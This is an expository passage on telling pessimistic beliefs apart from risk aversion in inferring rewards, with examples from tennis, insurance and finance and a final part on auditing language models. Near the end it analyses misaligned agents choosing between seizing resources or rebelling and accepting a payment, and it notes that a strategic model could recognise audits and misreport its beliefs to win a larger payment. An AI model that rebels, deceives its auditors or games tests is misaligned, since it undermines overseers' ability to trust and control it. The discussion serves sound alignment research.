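Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what it costs an observer to assume the wrong kind of bias. They model optimism and pessimism by changing the probability of each next state according to its value:

$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\,\omega\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]}$$

A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely, and a negative ω does the same for bad outcomes. Setting ω = −θ gives the same exponential tilt that the adversary applies under entropic risk. But Chan and colleagues' pessimist has no penalty term, so at ω = −0.1 it values the fast road at about −10.7, compared with −0.7 for the entropic robot.

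With this kind of pessimism, the agent's probabilities depend on what it stands to gain or lose. If the same agent considers a ticket that pays 10 when another vehicle crashes, it puts the probability of that crash at only about 0.04, because the crash would now benefit it.

Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with various biases in small random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. An observer who treated a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could infer the reward less accurately than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the initial guess. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed only noise.

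They also found that a bias can make rewards easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. In one grid world, the agent could reach either of two rewards but risked slipping into a hole on the way. From some positions, a rational agent moved away from the hole regardless of which reward was larger. An optimistic agent headed for the larger reward despite the risk, which revealed its preference.

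These simulations show how much it helps to know the type of bias, but not how to discover it in a real person. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a way to learn the relation between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. The method can handle unfamiliar biases, but it needs demonstrations with known rewards from demonstrators who behave the same way as the new demonstrator. It therefore depends on known rewards as much as Reddy and colleagues' first stage does.

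### What do tennis servers believe?

The study that Rawat and Rust cite is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), in which the server's known reward is winning the service game. The server chooses to aim each serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. To choose well, the server needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

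These probabilities may depend on the score and on the directions of earlier serves, which gives 324 possible situations. An unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, far too many for the available data. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the server's beliefs with 32 parameters.

The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues compare a server who maximises the chance of winning the whole game with others who think only about the current point or the current serve. In their data, Rafael Nadal won about 79 percent of his service games against Roger Federer. His inferred beliefs imply that he would win only 64 percent under the whole-game model, which makes him look very pessimistic, but 81 percent under the current-point model. An observer who did not know how far ahead Nadal planned could not tell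 whether he was pessimistic.

The whole-game model produces this pessimism because it allows for very little noise. A server whose choices had almost no noise would vary the direction only if all three directions seemed equally good. The estimation therefore adjusts the beliefs until the directions look equally good, which usually lowers the server's apparent chance of winning. The estimates also have to fit the results of the serves, so they are a compromise between what the server seems to expect and what happened. Of the ten pairings that Anderson and colleagues study most closely, the whole-game model fits best in only one, and the two models with shorter horizons fit best in seven.

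They conclude that the main fault in elite serving is false beliefs about which serves work, not an inability to plan. They estimate that the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 percent to about 92 percent if Djokovic did not adapt. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) found much less error. Across nearly half a million serves, men's win rates were very close to those predicted by game theory, and women's fitted somewhat less well. The theory predicts that a server who varies direction will win equally often with each choice, so no false belief is needed to explain the variation.

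This research only partly excludes risk aversion by assumption. The server's reward has just two possible values, so whatever the shape of the utility function, the server maximises expected utility by maximising the chance of winning. The same is true of a server who applies CVaR once to the result of the game. At a level of 0.25, a server who wins 80 percent of games values a game at 0.2, because the worst 25 games in a hundred include 20 losses and 5 wins. A higher chance of winning raises this value, unless the server still loses at least 25 percent of games, in which case the value stays at 0.

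A server who applies CVaR at every serve is different, because a first serve has three possible results. The server can win the point, lose it, or commit a fault and serve again. Suppose these are worth 1, 0 and 0.5.

| Direction of first serve | Wins point | Fault | Loses point | Expected value | CVaR at level 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.31 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

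A risk-neutral server with accurate beliefs serves to the left, but a server who uses CVaR at this level serves to the right. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that the second server had false beliefs. Knowing the reward does not rule out this kind of risk aversion, so the observer has to assume it is absent. The observer is also assuming what the reward is, since a server might save energy for a later game or enjoy hitting aces.

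### Asking instead of watching

An observer could avoid these problems by asking people what they believe, as Manski recommended. A second tennis study shows that people's answers may not match what they do. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight university players to point out the best places to aim their serves. An assistant marked each place with tape, and the players then hit 567 serves at the marks.

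The researchers compared the marks with the centre of each player's actual serves, separately for first and second serves and for four target areas. In 57 of the 64 comparisons, the mark was closer to the lines, and so riskier, than the centre of the serves. The centres were much closer to the best targets the researchers calculated than the marks were. An observer who relied on the stated targets would have thought the players more reckless than they were.

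These players named targets, not probabilities, and some of them saw the targets others had chosen. They also had no financial reason to answer carefully, whereas economists who ask for probabilities often pay people according to how accurate their answers are.

### Scoring rules and risk aversion

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a risk-neutral person gets the highest expected payment by reporting their true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic score. If someone reports a probability r for an event, the rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For a person who believes the probability is p, the expected payment is

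$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p.

A risk-averse person may report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe, giving up some expected payment to reduce their risk. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whether or not the event happens, so it carries no risk, and reports closer to 0.5 carry less risk than extreme ones.

Suppose an observer asks the delivery robots how likely another vehicle is to crash on the fast road. The CVaR robot with a level of 0.25 knows that the probability is 0.1. If it reports 0.1, it receives 0.19 after a crash and 0.99 otherwise. Crashes make up 0.4 of the worst quarter of outcomes, so this report is worth 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.67. Reporting 0.4 is worth 0.76, more than any other report. The robot therefore gives the same answer as the pessimist who believes the crash probability is 0.4.

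Asking about the opposite event does not separate these two robots, although opposite tickets can. Both robots report 0.6 for a safe arrival, because the rule pays the same for that report as for a report of 0.4 for a crash. Questions about combined events are more useful. Suppose a breakdown also has a probability of 0.1 and cannot happen on the same trip as a crash. The CVaR robot reports 0.4 for a crash, 0.4 for a breakdown and 0.5 for one or the other. A risk-neutral robot that believed a crash and a breakdown each had a probability of 0.4 would report 0.8 for one or the other.

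Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, propose a correction. The experimenter first asks for reports about events with known odds, such as the roll of a die, and records how far each person's reports depart from those odds, then reverses this distortion in the person's other reports. The CVaR robot reports 0.4 for an event with a known probability of 0.1, so the experimenter corrects its answer about the crash from 0.4 to 0.1. The pessimist reports known odds accurately, so its answer stays at 0.4.

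The correction works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. At a level of 0.25, the CVaR robot reports 0.5 for every event with a probability between 0.125 and 0.875, so the experimenter cannot tell which of these probabilities the robot believes. The correction also removes only the distortion that appears with known odds. If a person dislikes unknown odds in particular, that dislike still affects the corrected report.

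Another solution is to use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.75 gives the person a 0.75 chance of winning. There are then only two final outcomes, as in the tennis game, so a curved utility function no longer affects what the person reports. The CVaR robot also reports the truth if it applies its risk measure once to the final outcome. Reporting its true belief of 0.1 gives it a 0.91 chance of winning, compared with 0.82 if it reports 0.4.

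The table shows the best report for five agents. The agent with curved utility has no other wealth, and the last agent considers every crash probability from 0 to 0.4 possible and prepares for the worst.

| Agent | Quadratic score | Score corrected with known odds | Score used as chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, knows 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at level 0.25, knows 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
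| Utility √x, knows 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk-neutral, believes 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Considers 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The result for the CVaR robot depends on when it applies the risk measure. If it applies CVaR first to the prize draw and then to the vehicle's trip, its best report is 0, which would make it seem to be an optimist. A robot that applies CVaR once, at a level of 0.09 or less, values the payment at 0 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to tell the truth.

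People do not respond to this payment as the theory predicts either. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that participants gave fewer truthful reports when they had more information about how the payment worked. When participants chose directly among the payments the rule offers, most did not pick the one that should have been best for them. Their errors tended systematically towards the middle of the scale.

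The rule's weak incentives may contribute to this. For an event with a probability of 0.1, changing the report from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance of the prize from 0.19 to 0.51 if the event happens, and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.91 if it doesn't. The overall chance falls by only 0.04. A person could easily notice the large gain and overlook the smaller but more likely loss. For a rare accident, a report that moves towards the middle looks like pessimism, even if the person knows the true odds.

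### Insurance deductibles

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have to rely on choices that people have already made. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 households that had chosen deductibles (the part of each claim a household pays itself) for car and home insurance. They predicted each household's claim rate from its characteristics, then used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to a claim. Their model also allowed for a curved utility of money.

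The households acted as if claims were much more likely than predicted. A predicted probability of 2 percent had a weight of about 8 percent, 5 percent a weight of about 11 percent, and 10 percent a weight of about 16 percent. If we ignore the curvature of utility, a household with a claim rate of 10 percent should pay up to $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. With a weight of 16 percent, it would pay up to $80.

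A coherent risk measure can produce almost the same weights. If a household values each option at 94 percent of its expected reward plus 6 percent of its worst possible reward, its weights for the three claim rates are about 7.9, 10.7 and 15.4 percent. CVaR at a single level does not fit as well, because it would multiply all three rates by the same factor if they were below that level, whereas the estimated weight is four times the smallest rate but only 1.6 times the largest.

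A risk-neutral household that believed its claim rates were 8, 11 and 16 percent would make the same choices as one that knew the true rates but gave them these weights. Researchers who assume that households know their claim rates will attribute the extra weight to preferences, while researchers who assume risk neutrality will interpret the same numbers as estimates of beliefs.

### Can option prices separate beliefs from risk aversion?

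Financial markets present the same problem. Researchers can calculate state prices from the prices of options, which pay different amounts depending on how a stock index moves. A state price is the cost today of a contract that pays $1 if the economy is in a particular state next period. Investors may pay a high price for a contract that pays in a crash because they think a crash is likely, or because they would badly need the money if one happened.

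Stephen Ross claimed in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that state prices alone can separate these two reasons. Let A_ij be the price, when the economy is in state i, of $1 in state j next period. Ross assumes that

$$A_{ij} = \gamma\, f_{ij}\, \frac{m_j}{m_i},$$

where f_ij is the probability that investors give to moving from i to j, and m_i is the value to them of an extra dollar in state i. With n states, there are n² prices. The unknowns are n(n − 1) probabilities, n − 1 relative values of a dollar and the discount factor γ, which also add up to n².

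To solve for them, let z_i = 1/m_i. Because the probabilities from each state add up to 1,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, z_j = \gamma\, z_i.$$

A theorem by Perron and Frobenius implies that if the economy can eventually get from any state to any other, only one list of positive numbers z solves this equation, apart from its scale. The solution gives γ and the value of a dollar in each state, and the probabilities are then f_ij = A_ij z_j/(γ z_i).

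Take an economy with good and bad times and the following prices.

| State today | Price of $1 in good times next period | Price of $1 in bad times next period |
|---|---|---|
| Good times | 0.81 | 0.135 |
| Bad times | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The solution is γ = 0.9, with an extra dollar worth 1.5 times as much in bad times as in good times. The probability of moving from good times to bad is therefore 0.135/(0.9 × 1.5) = 0.1. An observer who assumed risk neutrality would divide 0.135 by the sum of the two prices in the first row and get about 0.14.

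In practice, researchers see only one row of the table, the prices in the economy's current state. Ross works out the other rows from options with different expiry dates, assuming that the table does not change over time.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that the current state alone determines the value of a dollar. If the economy is bad for two periods in a row, the formula gives a dollar the same value in both. But the second bad period may leave investors permanently poorer than the first did, which would make an extra dollar even more valuable.

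Suppose every period is bad with probability 0.1, and each bad period doubles the value of an extra dollar, while a good period leaves it unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, $1 paid only if the next period is good has a price of 0.81 today, and $1 paid only if it is bad has a price of 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. These prices don't depend on today's state, so both rows of the table are the same. Ross's method therefore assigns a dollar the same value in both states and gives bad times a probability of 0.18/0.99, or about 0.18. The investors have accurate beliefs and are averse to risk, but the method classifies them as risk-neutral and pessimistic.

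*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2016) shows more generally that when shocks have permanent effects on how investors value money, the recovered probabilities combine investors' beliefs with an adjustment for long-term risk. Many standard asset-pricing models contain permanent effects large enough to matter. The theorem is correct, but it separates beliefs from risk attitudes only in economies that meet its assumption.

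### What each method holds fixed

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) distinguish the factors an observer imposes on a model of behaviour from those the observer learns from data. Methods for measuring beliefs differ mainly in which factors they impose.

| Method | What the observer holds fixed | What the observer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, first stage | Rewards in the known tasks, risk neutrality | Believed dynamics |
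| Reddy and colleagues, second stage | Believed dynamics, risk neutrality | Goals in new tasks |
| Inverse rational control | Structure of the task, risk neutrality | A few beliefs and rewards |
| Tennis serves | Reward for winning, planning horizon, risk neutrality at each serve | Beliefs about each serve |
| Quadratic score | Risk neutrality | Reported belief |
| Correction with known odds | Beliefs about events with known odds | Distortion caused by risk attitude, then other beliefs |
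| Score used as chance of a prize | Preference for a higher chance of winning | Reported belief |
| Insurance deductibles | Claim rates that households believe | Weight given to a claim |
| Option prices | Value of a dollar depends only on the current state | Beliefs and risk attitude |

An observer can sometimes make sure that the quantity held fixed is known. An experimenter can use a fair die or tell players where to land a spacecraft, but a researcher who studies insurance records cannot choose what households believe about their claim rates.

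An observer with enough control could combine these methods. It could infer the demonstrator's risk attitude from bets on dice, then its beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and finally its rewards from its behaviour in new tasks. This would work only if the demonstrator treated the risks in each task as it treats dice and kept the same beliefs from one task to the next.

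## Can an auditor tell which kind of caution an AI system has?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People increasingly use these models to choose investments, suggest diagnoses and carry out tasks. Suppose an auditor finds that a model turns down gambles with a good average payoff. Like the delivery robot, the model may be risk-averse, or it may overestimate the chance of losing. The auditor can run experiments that are impossible with people, but some methods that work on people depend on conditions that may not hold for the model.

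Here, saying that a model believes a probability means only that the probability helps explain its choices, whether or not the model has experiences.

### What the auditor controls

An auditor can ask a model the same question a thousand times in separate sessions, with no memory carried between them. People remember earlier questions, and asking someone for a probability can change what they do next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for the probability in one session and the decision in another. The auditor can also show the model an accident record in one run and withhold it in the next.

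A single run is sometimes enough to measure how strongly a model prefers the safe option. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every token it could produce, and it picks each one with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is the economists' formula for noisy choice, except that here the researcher can read the scores and set the noise τ. Suppose a model behaves like the CVaR robot with a level of 0.25, and scores the fast road −2 and the safe road 5. With τ = 1, it takes the fast road about once in 1,100 trips, so an observer would need thousands of trips to estimate the gap of 7, while an auditor who can read the scores sees it immediately. But a model that behaves like the pessimist would have the same two scores, so reading them does not show which kind of caution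 the model has.

An auditor needs access to the inside of the model to read the scores. Some developers provide this by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model computes its output. For other models, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or has to estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers. With full access, the auditor can also examine the activations, the intermediate results of the computation, and train a copy of the model to have a known attitude. The auditor can then test the measuring method on that copy.

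### What the auditor cannot take for granted

A scoring rule works only if the respondent wants the payment. Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model, or to offer it a credible incentive in a simulation. An auditor can promise points or money in a prompt, but does not know whether the model values them.

The model also may not rely solely on the odds stated in a prompt. If the prompt gives the fast road a crash probability of 0.1, the model may combine that figure with what it learned in training about fast roads, or about offers that look too good. An economist in a laboratory can demonstrate the odds by rolling a die in front of the participants, but an auditor can usually only supply more text.

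### Measured risk attitudes

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve language models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and made them answer with a single letter. The models could not reason in writing first. The researchers also swapped the labels on every pair, to cancel any preference for the option in a particular position. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

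$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation, and β the strength of the risk aversion. This is the expected value of the curved utility function x − βx², not a coherent risk measure.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011, a range wide enough to change decisions. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, and another an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent. A model would choose the first if its β were below about 0.0057, so the least risk-averse model in the study would choose it and the most risk-averse would not.

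These estimates assume that the models believe the stated figures. If two models had the same β, but one acted as if every standard deviation were 1.9 times the stated figure, its estimated β would be almost four times as high, which is about the whole range in the study. The estimates describe how models respond to stated risks, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether a cautious model dislikes those risks or believes the prompt understates them.

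The models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But when both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two over the other. An auditor who compares the values of opposite bets needs to rule out such effects, because a change in wording or layout could produce the same pattern as a risk envelope.

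Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on a known attitude. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to choose portfolios with the probabilities implied by a β of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios not used in training, the method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, so it can measure an attitude that the researchers installed. However, the training target specified only how often the model should choose each option, so a copy that learned to exaggerate the stated risks could meet it almost as well as one that learned to dislike them.

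*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) estimated the certain payment that a model values as much as a gamble. In one experiment, the gamble offered a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (here a unit of reward) and otherwise nothing. The certain payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers presented each amount 50 times. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the equivalent payment rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral, and a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 would score about that.

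A model could value the gamble at 7.57 for either of the usual two reasons. It could accept the odds and use CVaR at a level of about 0.80, or it could be risk-neutral and put its chance of winning at 38 percent. The prompt gives the odds without naming an event, so an auditor can't offer the opposite bet. If the prompt tied the prize to a coin landing heads, the auditor could also offer a prize for tails. The CVaR model would value both bets at 7.57, while a risk-neutral model that thought heads had a 38 percent chance would value the bet on tails at about 12.4.

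Newer models were generally closer to risk neutrality, apparently because they calculate the expected payoff and choose the higher one. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk averse and more sensitive to the subject of the choice. Its equivalent payment also varied more between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while the three other recent models in that comparison were each below 0.04. A risk-neutral answer to an explicit gamble is fairly strong evidence that the model accepted the stated odds, because otherwise its disbelief and risk attitude would have to cancel out. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict what a model does in more realistic tasks.

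### When the odds are not in the prompt

In many real decisions, nobody states the odds. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026) studied medical diagnosis, where a model must estimate the probability of an illness from the patient's details. They asked each model for that probability and, in a separate session, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how heavily each model weighted a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, assuming that it minimises expected cost.

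This design requires the model to act on the probability it reports, but not to accept any stated odds. If a model cannot defer and diagnoses an illness whenever it reports a probability above 0.2, it appears to weight a missed illness four times as heavily as a false alarm, because the expected harms are equal at that threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If it acts on 0.4 when it reports 0.2, the true ratio is only 1.5.

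The researchers tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The estimated costs and reported probabilities together matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions. The costs the models gave when asked directly matched only 24 to 60 percent, so asking a model about its values was much less informative than watching it choose.

The researchers then added the true probability of the illness to the prompt. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, replacing those beliefs while keeping the estimated costs fixed should have predicted the effect. These predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvements. When the costs could change too, the correlation was 0.75. With an explicit probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis.

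This is a problem for the test with certified odds, which treats a switch to the fast road as a sign of earlier pessimism. If a language model becomes bolder after reading a probability, the number may also have changed how the model weighs the outcomes. The implied costs changed substantially even when the number in the prompt was the model's own estimate, copied from another session. That estimate would have given the model no new information if the model was already acting on it.

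An auditor can use that result as a control by giving the model the true probability in one group of runs and the model's own estimate, in the same wording, in another. If the model becomes equally less cautious in both groups, the presence of a number explains the change. If it becomes less cautious only with the true probability, its earlier estimate was probably part of the reason for its caution. This comparison still depends on whether the model's reported estimate is the one it uses.

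### Does a model act on the belief it reports?

The other study by Yamin and colleagues tests this directly. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 of the 100. If 0.3 reflects all the information the model has about each patient's chance of illness, its choice of those 40 is unrelated to who is ill, so about 12 of them should be ill. If 24 are ill, the model used information that its reported probabilities left out. It acted as if the probability were 0.6 for the patients it diagnosed and 0.1 for the rest.

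The general argument has three steps.

1. The expected utility of an action depends on the probability of illness and on how good the action is with and without the illness.
2. Two patients for whom the model has the same belief therefore give every action the same expected utility. The model chooses each action with the same probability for both, and any remaining variation is noise unrelated to the illness.
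3. Among patients with the same belief, the action carries no further information about who is ill. If it does carry such information among patients with the same reported belief, the report is not the belief that the model acts on.

An auditor can check a model's reports without first determining its utility function or attitude to risk. Yamin and colleagues show that the argument also covers the kind of risk aversion described by prospect theory, a psychological model of choice. It covers a CVaR agent with a single reference belief too, because the value of each action to that agent depends only on that belief and the outcomes. However, the argument assumes that the model cares about the patient's other details only as evidence of illness. Without that assumption, any behaviour would be consistent with any belief.

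A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add a second one. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. They prove that a model that passes both tests behaves the same as some nearly rational agent that believes the reports.

They applied the tests to the same four models and four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried some information about the illness that the report did not. Adding the action to the report reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 percent for the other three, though for two of those three the margin of error included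 zero. The models did better on the second test, where the only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

A third check tested whether incentives affected the reports. The researchers told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error, as in the quadratic scoring rule. Three models' reports changed no more than when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed considerably more. Stable reports are reassuring, but they do not show that the promised score gave the models any reason to be honest.

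A consistent pessimist can misreport its beliefs and still pass the tests. Suppose a model reports the true probability of an event but acts on six times the odds, so it reports 0.1 and acts on 0.4. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so the action adds no information once the auditor knows the report. The model's belief also rises with its report, so its choices shift in the right direction. An auditor who accepted the report of 0.1 would attribute the model's caution to its values or its attitude to risk.

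An auditor can detect this model by having it choose between two bets with the same prize. One ticket pays unless a vehicle crashes on the fast road, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 85 of the 100 balls are red. A model that acts on a crash probability of 0.1 prefers the first ticket, which has a 90 percent chance of paying, whether it has a curved utility function or uses CVaR at a level of 0.25, which values the tickets at 0.6 and 0.4 of the prize. The pessimistic model gives the first ticket only a 60 percent chance of paying, so it prefers the urn. The auditor has to assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not there is a crash, and that the model uses the stated contents of the urn. If the prompt also states the crash probability and the model treats both figures as equally unreliable, the choice may not show which kind of caution it has.

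### Beliefs decoded from activations

Activations could provide evidence of a model's beliefs that does not depend on its own reports. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a model with published weights, as it moved through a small grid. To reach the goal, it had to pick up a key and go through a locked door. They trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact from activations, to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

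The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer how much the agent valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best one, given the decoded belief and the inferred values. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing.

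The smaller gap did not come from clearer beliefs. On grid states held out from its training, the probe identified the model's exact position in 35 percent of cases before the model reasoned, but in only 13 percent afterwards. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and still tried to move that way. An auditor who assumed that actions follow directly from beliefs would have concluded that the model did not know about the wall.

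Some of the gap may reflect errors in the inferred values. After reasoning, the value model predicted only 45 percent of the agent's actions on new states, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four directions.

Okcu and colleagues also found that a probe can decode information that has little influence on the model's action. Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision strongly changed its choice, but their edits to its activations gave only limited control over that choice.

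The experiment concerned the current state of a grid that the model could see in full, and each move had only one possible result, so it did not test beliefs about odds. For the delivery robot's fork, an auditor would need a probe for the crash probability and evidence that the model uses the decoded number. If the prompt mentions a probability of 0.1, a probe may recover 0.1 only because the model has read it. A better test would edit the decoded probability and see whether the choice changes. If the choice stayed the same, the auditor could not tell whether the model's caution had another source or the edit had missed the part of the computation that affects the choice.

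### Training a model to avoid risk

Some researchers want to make AI agents cautious on purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) starts from an argument by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill about misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such an agent could either try to seize a large amount of resources or accept a payment to cooperate. If it is risk-neutral, it may value even a small chance of an enormous gain more than any payment people could afford. People could make a deal with an agent for which extra resources quickly lose value, because it would accept a modest payment.

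The target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with utility u(x) = −exp(−αx) and α = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this utility values gambles by entropic risk with θ = α. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to it, so it would rather take a certain $40. It still accepts good gambles, such as a 75 percent chance of $600 instead of a certain $5. Its choices do not depend on its wealth, so a trainer can work out the right answer without knowing how much money it has.

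Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a character with this attitude, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave a description to one copy of a model, the teacher, and trained a second copy, which did not see the description, to respond as the teacher would. They trained it on 960 open-ended situations and tested it on choices between two options with numerical probabilities, which they had left out of the training. They tried twelve descriptions on each of four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

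The Gemma models learned to behave almost as cautiously as their teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less on the standard test questions. When the questions took a different form, such as a decision hidden in a longer piece of work, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target option in 90 and 95 percent of cases. Models trained directly on the standard questions chose it in 46 to 57 percent. For Gemma, direct training did at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on gambles about which a CARA agent would be nearly indifferent.

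All four models became more inclined towards smaller, sooner rewards, which the researchers treat as an unintended side effect. This shift could reflect impatience or doubt that later rewards will arrive, so, as with the caution itself, it is unclear whether preferences or beliefs explain it.

These tests score choices against the stated odds, so they do not show whether training changed the models' values or their beliefs. In one question, an agent with $70,000 can choose an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble it chooses fails. The CARA agent takes the first option because it has the smaller chance of ruin. A risk-neutral agent that accepted the first option's stated odds would make the same choice only if it believed the chance of winning $890,000 was below about 9 percent. An agent is unlikely to misread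 the odds by that much, but it could plausibly doubt that anyone would pay out $890,000.

### Would the caution survive better evidence?

The source of an agent's caution matters when making deals with it. The comparison below is an inference from the two models of caution, and none of these experiments tested it. Suppose a successful rebellion would give an agent $1 billion and a failed one would give it nothing. The table shows the smallest guaranteed payment for which the agent would give up the attempt.

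| Chance of success the agent believes | Risk-neutral agent | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 million | $70 | Less than 1 cent |
| 0.1 | $100 million | $11 |
| 0.5 | $500 million | $69 |
| 0.9 | $900 million | $230 |
| 0.99 | $990 million | $461 |

A risk-neutral agent that sees almost no chance of success and a CARA agent that thinks its chance is 0.5 would both accept about $70. If the risk-neutral agent learned that its chance was also 0.5, its price would rise to $500 million. Caution that comes from pessimism about success can therefore disappear as the agent gets better evidence or becomes more capable. The CARA agent's price also rises with its chance of success, but only by about $230 each time its chance of failure falls by a factor of ten. Its caution would fade only if it became nearly certain of success, or if something changed its values.

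The CARA agent's choice still depends on its beliefs, because it may doubt that people will pay. If it gets nothing when they break their promise, a promise it thinks they will keep with probability 0.5 is worth at most $69 to it, however large the promised payment. If it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise, no promised payment is enough to stop it from rebelling for a prize this large. An auditor who has confirmed that an agent is risk-averse therefore also needs to know how likely it thinks people are to keep their promises.

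An auditor could look for changes in belief by giving the model the comparison between a ticket and an urn before and after training, with the ticket as a bet on whether some other system succeeds at a risky task. The auditor varies the number of red balls until the model is indifferent. If training makes the model more cautious but leaves this number unchanged, it probably changed the model's values or its attitude to risk. If the model now treats success as less likely, pessimism explains at least part of the new caution. The auditor could then show the model a record of successful attempts and check whether its caution fades more than it does after an equally long record about something irrelevant.

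These results may not carry over to other situations even if the model is honest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared the preferences that models showed in standard economic tests with their behaviour in three games about sharing and cooperation. The tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The study concerned social preferences, not attitudes to risk, but it suggests that an auditor should measure caution in tasks that resemble the model's work.

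A strategic model is a more serious problem. If it recognises a test, it can choose as a cautious agent would and report matching beliefs. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognises it every time. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Deals could also give a model a reason to mislead. If the audit determines the size of the payment, an agent that would accept $70 gains by appearing risk-neutral and confident of success. An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from ordinary work, but then has less control over the odds and the stakes.

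## Does it matter which explanation is true, and is there always a fact about it?

Suppose a software assistant plans trips for a person who faces the same fork as the delivery robot and always avoids the fast road. The assistant is told the rewards and the true odds, but not whether the person wrongly believes that the crash probability is 0.4, or knows the odds and uses CVaR at a level of 0.25. Either way, the person values the fast road at −2.

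### The assistant's dilemma

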